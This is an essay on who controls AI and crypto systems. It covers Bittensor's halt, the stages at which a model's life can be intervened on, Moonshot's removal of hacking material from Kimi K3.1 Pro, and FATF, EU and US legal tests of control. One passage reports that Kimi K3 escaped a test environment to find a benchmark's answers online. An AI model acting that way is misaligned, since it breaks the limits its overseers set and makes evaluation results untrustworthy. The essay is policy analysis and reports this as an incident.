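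| Infura outage, 2020 | Hosting | Infura, by accident | 1 | Another node provider, or one's own node |
| Anthropic suspension, 2026 | Weights and hosting | Anthropic, on a government order | 1 company, under 1 government | Other developers' models |

No one could have predicted any of this from Bittensor's stake figures. Going by those figures, perhaps three to five wallets could decide miners' pay in a typical subnet, but those wallets had no part in the halt and no formal say over upgrades. For the Infura outage, the relevant figure would have been the share of wallets and applications that relied on each node provider. Figures for Ethereum's mining pools would not have helped predict the outage, nor would a count of its nodes, which numbered in the thousands.

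The Minimum Decentralization Test would have done better, since the Foundation is a single legal person and could stop the ledger. But the test works only if the investigator lists the right layer. An investigator who examined Bittensor's stake, miners and subnet owners in detail, but not who ran the machines that produce blocks, would have concluded that Bittensor passed.

The token sales are harder to fit into any of these measures. A holder's share of a subnet's tokens roughly indicates how much damage a sale could do, but under the rule at the time, the damage also depended on how much other people were buying that week. The same sale might have gone unnoticed in March, when a lot of money was flowing into Covenant's subnets, but cut off most of their income in April.

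## What concentration means for misuse and oversight

The Opentensor Foundation stopped Bittensor's ledger within 35 minutes of the first theft, but stopping the ledger would not affect a copy of Covenant-72B on someone's own server. A party that fully controls one stage of a model's life may have no control over the next, so a high concentration figure doesn't by itself mean that anyone can prevent misuse.

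### From chip sale to repair

| Stage | Who could intervene | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Chip designers, foundries, governments that license exports | Refuse or delay the next sale | Recall weights that someone trained on earlier chips |
| Training | Organiser, coordinator, owners of rented machines | Change the data, exclude a contributor, stop the run | Stop others from continuing with a saved copy |
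| Publication | Developer, file-hosting site | Hold the model back, alter it first, attach a licence | Recall copies |
| Hosting | Companies that run the model for customers | Refuse customers, filter requests | Switch off a home server |
| Use | The user, the host if there is one, the police | Refuse a request, investigate a crime | Watch what people do on their own machines |
| Repair | Developer, repackagers, every operator | Publish or install a corrected version | Make other operators install it |

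Chip sales are the most concentrated stage, since most advanced chips come from TSMC's factories, but intervention there is imprecise and slow. It is imprecise because a seller knows how many chips a customer wants but often knows little about what the customer will compute with them. It is slow because refusing a customer's next order leaves the chips they already have, which keep working for years.

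A training coordinator is much better informed, because it can see what the model is learning and how capable it has become. It can also stop the run the same day. It loses its power over the model once other people have the final weights.

Publication is the last point at which one party's decision affects every future copy. A developer can attach conditions, as the Chinese company Moonshot did in July 2026 when it published its model Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence may deter a company with lawyers and a reputation, but is unlikely to deter a criminal whom Moonshot can't identify.

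A host's power over users depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 59 cards. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore go through a hosting company, which can refuse them. A model with 8 billion weights needs only one card, so people can run it on their own machines, as many of the exposed Ollama machines do, and neither its developer nor any hosting company can switch it off. The main protection against misuse is then ordinary criminal law, which usually applies only after someone has done harm.

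Repair is the stage people are most likely to forget. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. By then its weights were public, so Moonshot could correct its own service and train a successor, but anyone else with a copy could keep using the old version.

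Concentrated hosting helps much more with accidents than with deliberate misuse. Suppose five companies answer 90% of the requests to a model, and thousands of small servers answer the rest. If the model turns out to give dangerous medical advice, the five companies can make 90% of requests safer by installing a correction the same day. But someone who wants the uncorrected version can use one of the small servers. The combined share of the largest hosts is therefore a good guide to how quickly people can fix an accident, but not to whether they can stop a determined wrongdoer. Similarly, sanctioned transactions on Ethereum got through because they needed only one willing block producer.

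Partial coverage still helps somewhat against misuse. The remaining copies may be slower or take more skill to use, which is enough to discourage some people.

### What changes when training spreads out

Ansari gives three reasons why governments prefer to regulate computing power instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs are easy to detect because they need a lot of equipment and electricity. Sellers can refuse to sell advanced chips to certain buyers. And the number of operations in a run gives a rough measure of how capable the model will be. Kryś and colleagues examine to what extent these advantages remain when many sites or owners share the training.

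They expect powerful models to spread to more people, partly because of decentralized training but also because of better algorithms, more efficient hardware and distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. They think scattered machines are especially well suited to improving an existing model, as INTELLECT-2's contributors did.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether this spread is good or bad. They want governments to judge it by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. By that standard, Covenant-72B probably adds very little risk, because it performs about as well as a Meta model that people have been able to download since 2023. That could change if decentralized projects came close to the frontier, or if the companies that publish the best open-weight models stopped doing so. Kryś and colleagues also say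 that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind and defences are good enough.

Training dispersed among many parties is harder to detect in principle, and rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size may miss it. But the five decentralized runs described earlier were public, since it is hard to recruit strangers without advertising. Oversight of ordinary data centres is also limited. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own computing figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could help, because they already show who rents how many chips, but they don't cover machines that people own.

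The ability to shut a model down matters most to people who fear catastrophic misuse, or a model that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Kryś and colleagues add that the "no off-switch" problem of true peer-to-peer networks is worse when the model is an agent acting on its own. None of the five runs used such a network. Each had a named organiser, and Pluralis-8B depended on the company's own machines. The companies in this field could be ordered to stop training more easily than the word "decentralized" implies, though such an order wouldn't affect existing models.

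Kryś and colleagues argue for export controls on the grounds that a capable model still takes a huge number of chips, even though the new methods change how people can use them. If a decentralized group finds a better method, a big company can copy it and apply it to far more hardware. Fast memory also favours rich buyers, since it often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could pay more attention to memory speed and to the links between chips in the same server, which matter a great deal for training at scale.

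This argument is convincing about who can build the next frontier model, if governments can enforce the controls. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, and those controls give American officials no power over the weights it has since published.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

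Moonshot made more use of the publication stage with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this improvement to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept the general programming material.

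Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real programs, including the Linux kernel, and gave each model three attempts at each task. The released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version solved 90.5%, so the removals doubled the failure rate. But K3, the older model, had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin, so the new model is far better at hacking even with the removals.

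Everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the reduced version, including companies that host it and people who repackage or fine-tune it. Moonshot didn't need to persuade them or even know who they were. Removing the material also protects differently from teaching a model to refuse certain requests, because it reduces the skill itself.

The decision affects only copies of this model and models built from it. A user who wants more hacking ability can choose another model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scores 85.7% on the same test according to Moonshot's own figures. Someone could also try to restore the missing skills with further training, although this would take considerable hardware for a model of nearly three trillion weights. If Moonshot removed too little, it can correct that only in the next release.

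It may also have removed too much for some users. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, especially old programs that nobody checks, but those organisations get the weaker model too. With a hosted model, Moonshot could offer the full version to security teams whose identity it had verified, but open weights are the same for everyone.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule sets no fixed limit, so the hacking ability Moonshot considers acceptable in an open model will rise as closed models improve.

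A developer that can remove hacking material for every downstream user could use the same power for a worse purpose, such as removing a political subject, and users would have no say in that either. The developers are also not fully independent of each other, because one government has authority over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that China proposed export controls in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft covers particular technologies and was still open for comment, but it shows why China's combined share of open models matters for some questions, even though the companies compete.

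### How the law tests for control

Financial regulators have dealt with supposedly ownerless systems for longer than AI regulators have. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, applies its rules to a decentralized finance service if a person has "control or sufficient influence" over it. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) lists abilities that point to such control, including directing what the system does, changing or stopping it, admitting or removing participants, spending its treasury, and appointing or dismissing the people who run it.

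The first three of these closely match the four abilities that make up effective control. The other two are ways of getting those abilities, since whoever appoints the keyholders can usually influence what they sign. Someone who makes a lot of money from the service may also count as a controller, but people whose tokens merely rise in price do not.

FATF suggests looking for evidence both on the ledger and outside it. The ledger may show who can upgrade the program, who receives its fees and whether a few accounts have most of the votes. Evidence outside the ledger includes who runs the main website, who employs the developers and who decides what they work on. FATF also warns that one person may spread votes over seemingly unrelated wallets, and that delegation can conceal how much power a large holder has.

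FATF gives an example of a service that was decentralized in name only. The company bZeroX transferred its trading software to a DAO, later known as Ooki DAO. The company's founders told their community that the move would help them avoid American law, but they kept tokens that let them propose and vote on changes. In June 2023 a judge ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Nobody had appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the ruling carries limited weight as a precedent.

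If a service really has no controller, FATF's standards don't apply to it. FATF instead advises governments to work through the regulated businesses around the service, such as exchanges that turn its tokens into ordinary money. It recommends the same approach when someone controls the service but the authorities can't identify them. For an open-weight model, the equivalent would be to regulate large hosting companies, since nobody can control every copy.

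Few countries have put this into practice. In FATF's survey, 132 of 143 jurisdictions hadn't applied the standards to the decentralized finance services that qualify, and only two of 142 had licensed or registered one (Regulation Tomorrow, *FATF targeted report on regulatory challenges from DeFi*, 2026). The test also covers only financial services, so lending a graphics card to a training run wouldn't make anyone subject to it.

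The preamble to the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, excludes services provided in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary, but the regulation still covers services that are only partly decentralised. The regulation doesn't define "fully". If one company runs a service's main website, a strict regulator could decide that this is enough to lose the exemption, while a lenient one could look only at the program on the blockchain.

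In the United States, the House version of the CLARITY Act includes the 20% limit on certain owners' tokens, among other conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) describes a merged Senate version from July that largely keeps the Senate Banking Committee's approach, which puts more emphasis on who has unilateral authority. The September motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, leaving it pending, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

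The EU's AI Act places most of the legal duties for a model on its provider, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when many parties train a model together, the provider will usually be the coordinator, although it could be the group as a whole.

For the five runs described earlier, this rule would probably make the organiser the provider and leave the people who lent machines with no duties. That seems fair, since the organiser chose the model, data and settings in every case. The rule would be much harder to apply to a group that had no coordinator and published its model under a shared project name.

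The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier training has grown so fast. The change would leave decentralized runs even further below the threshold.

### Legal tests and formulas

The 20% limit is a threshold on the top-1 share. A network where five holders have 19% of the tokens each and a sixth has 5% meets the limit, yet any three of the large holders have a majority. A network with one holder at 21% and 7,900 others at 0.01% each fails, although the large holder would need 2,901 small ones to form a majority. The limit guarantees a Nakamoto coefficient of at least 3, but it does not guarantee that power is spread any more widely than that.

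The limit also depends on identifying owners. The House bill treats groups under common control as one, but a company that splits its tokens among several accounts will fail the test only if somebody finds the connection.

FATF gives the example of a service where fewer than 1% of wallets hold a majority of the votes. Lui and Sun used this measure for Bittensor, and it has the same weakness here, because a percentage of wallets doesn't show how many parties control them. But FATF treats such figures only as clues and tells supervisors to check what the votes allow their holders to do.

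| Legal test | What decides the result | Closest measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Whether anyone can make or strongly influence key decisions | The four abilities, checked at every layer | Two authorities may judge the same facts differently |
| EU crypto-asset regulation | Whether there is any intermediary | Minimum Decentralization Test | No definition of "fully decentralised" |
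| US House bill | A 20% limit, among other conditions | Top-1 share | Three holders with 19% each can meet the limit |
| EU AI Act | Who developed the model and put it on the market | None | The provider may be unable to act once others have copies |

FATF's approach is the best of these for finding effective control, because it would reveal an upgrade key or a company-run server that token shares miss, but it is also the slowest and least predictable. A project can calculate before launch whether it meets a 20% limit, but it may not learn whether it has "sufficient influence" over a service until a regulator investigates. A sensible rule might use the numerical limits to choose which projects to examine first and the list of abilities to decide each case.

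### Decentralization as protection

Supporters of decentralized AI argue that it protects people from abuse by companies and governments. Kryś and colleagues cite arguments that people and countries could lose economic and political power if they depend on a few AI providers, and they suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help. Decentralized training might also let people contribute private data, such as their conversations, without handing it to a central company.

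Jake Brukhman, whose investment firm CoinFund has backed Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Gensyn, goes further. His *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes decentralized training as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The 2026 runs don't support this, since they show decentralized training growing no faster than the frontier. The Decentralization Research Center makes the more modest claim that the alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

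Adding volunteers doesn't protect anyone from an organiser who still chooses the data. People are protected when they have their own copy of the weights, which Anthropic's customers lacked when it suspended its newest models in June. Open weights provide this protection even when a single company trained the model.

The protection also covers people who mean harm, and supporters don't have a complete answer to that. They can reasonably reply that a government able to switch off a criminal's model could also switch off a journalist's. Which danger is greater depends on what the model can do. Many more people would want a universal off-switch for a model that helps design weapons than for one that writes school essays.

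### Concentration as a basis for oversight

People who favour oversight argue that concentration already exists and that governments should use it while they can. A handful of chip companies and large hosts are easier to regulate than millions of users. Hosts could check the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, much as banks check their customers. Ansari rates this as possible in the near term, though companies would have to cooperate, since each can see only its own customers.

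Critics reply that companies also use these positions for their own purposes. Nvidia's 2017 licence change kept gaming-card drivers out of most data centres, and there is no reason to think it made anyone safer. A government might use its authority over chips to hurt a trade rival or a domestic opponent. These are good reasons to limit the power by law. Ignoring the power is harder to justify, because TSMC and ASML will keep their positions for years whether or not anyone regulates them.

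Timing is a more practical difficulty. Ansari warns that developing and installing the technology to check how people use chips may take about as long as chipmaking stays concentrated. By the time governments can use that technology to enforce detailed rules, other countries may be able to make chips that lack it.

### Can anyone govern general computing?

Some sceptics think that both groups exaggerate what regulators can do. The writer Cory Doctorow made the general argument in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones a government dislikes, so attempts to do it end up putting software on people's machines that monitors them or overrides their commands.

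The sceptics are largely right about small models on home computers, because a government couldn't enforce a ban on them without searching a great many private machines. The sceptics' case is weaker for models like Kimi K3, which need dozens of graphics cards and so will mostly run at sites that have an electricity bill and an owner who could be penalised.

This reply may get weaker with time. Better algorithms and distillation make smaller models more capable, so a home computer may one day run a model as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro is now. Oversight of hosts would then have given society time to build other defences. Kryś and colleagues support calls for more research on making society resilient to capable AI, which would be useful whichever side is right. For example, repairing a flaw in widely used software protects people from attackers whatever model they use.

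### What to do with hidden chokepoints

A chokepoint is hidden when the people who depend on it don't know that it exists or who holds it. Miners in some small pools may not have known that their templates matched AntPool's, and many MetaMask users learned about Infura only when it failed. A government that discovers such a chokepoint could use it quietly, require its removal, or make its holder accountable.

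Using concentrated control secretly is tempting because the target has no time to prepare. It would probably work well only once, because people would look for alternatives as soon as they found out. Participants who had believed the system was independent would also have good reason to distrust the next one, including its safety measures.

Removing a chokepoint is the best choice when it is easy to do and the chokepoint does little to prevent harm. When only the coordinator of a training run has the latest weights, giving every contributor a copy preserves everyone's work if the coordinator goes bankrupt. But nobody can then withdraw the model, so this makes more sense for a model like Covenant-72B than for one with dangerous new abilities. Other chokepoints can't be removed soon, however much anyone spends, and no law could create a second maker of EUV machines by next year.

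Some emergency switches are worth keeping. The Foundation's ability to stop Bittensor's ledger probably prevented further thefts in 2024. If a rule imposes duties only on systems that someone controls, developers have a reason to remove these switches, or to pretend they have, as Ooki DAO's founders pretended to give up control. FATF's guidance partly avoids this problem because an emergency function that a project openly maintains for security doesn't necessarily count as control, but secret access that one person can use alone often does.

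To be accountable, the holder of any remaining chokepoint would publish what it can do and under what conditions, and record each use. An emergency stop could also expire after a day or two unless a separate group renewed it. With such a rule, Bittensor's users would have known in July 2024 how long their funds might stay frozen and who could extend the freeze. The holder should also have to try any available narrower measure first. For example, the bridge operators trapped nearly a third of the stolen tokens without stopping the whole ledger.

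Publicly naming the people who hold the keys lets thieves and hostile governments know whom to threaten. A project could instead publish how many keyholders there are, which organisations employ them and how many signatures a change requires, and give the keyholders' names only to a court or regulator. Outsiders could then calculate the smallest number of independent organisations that could together approve a change.
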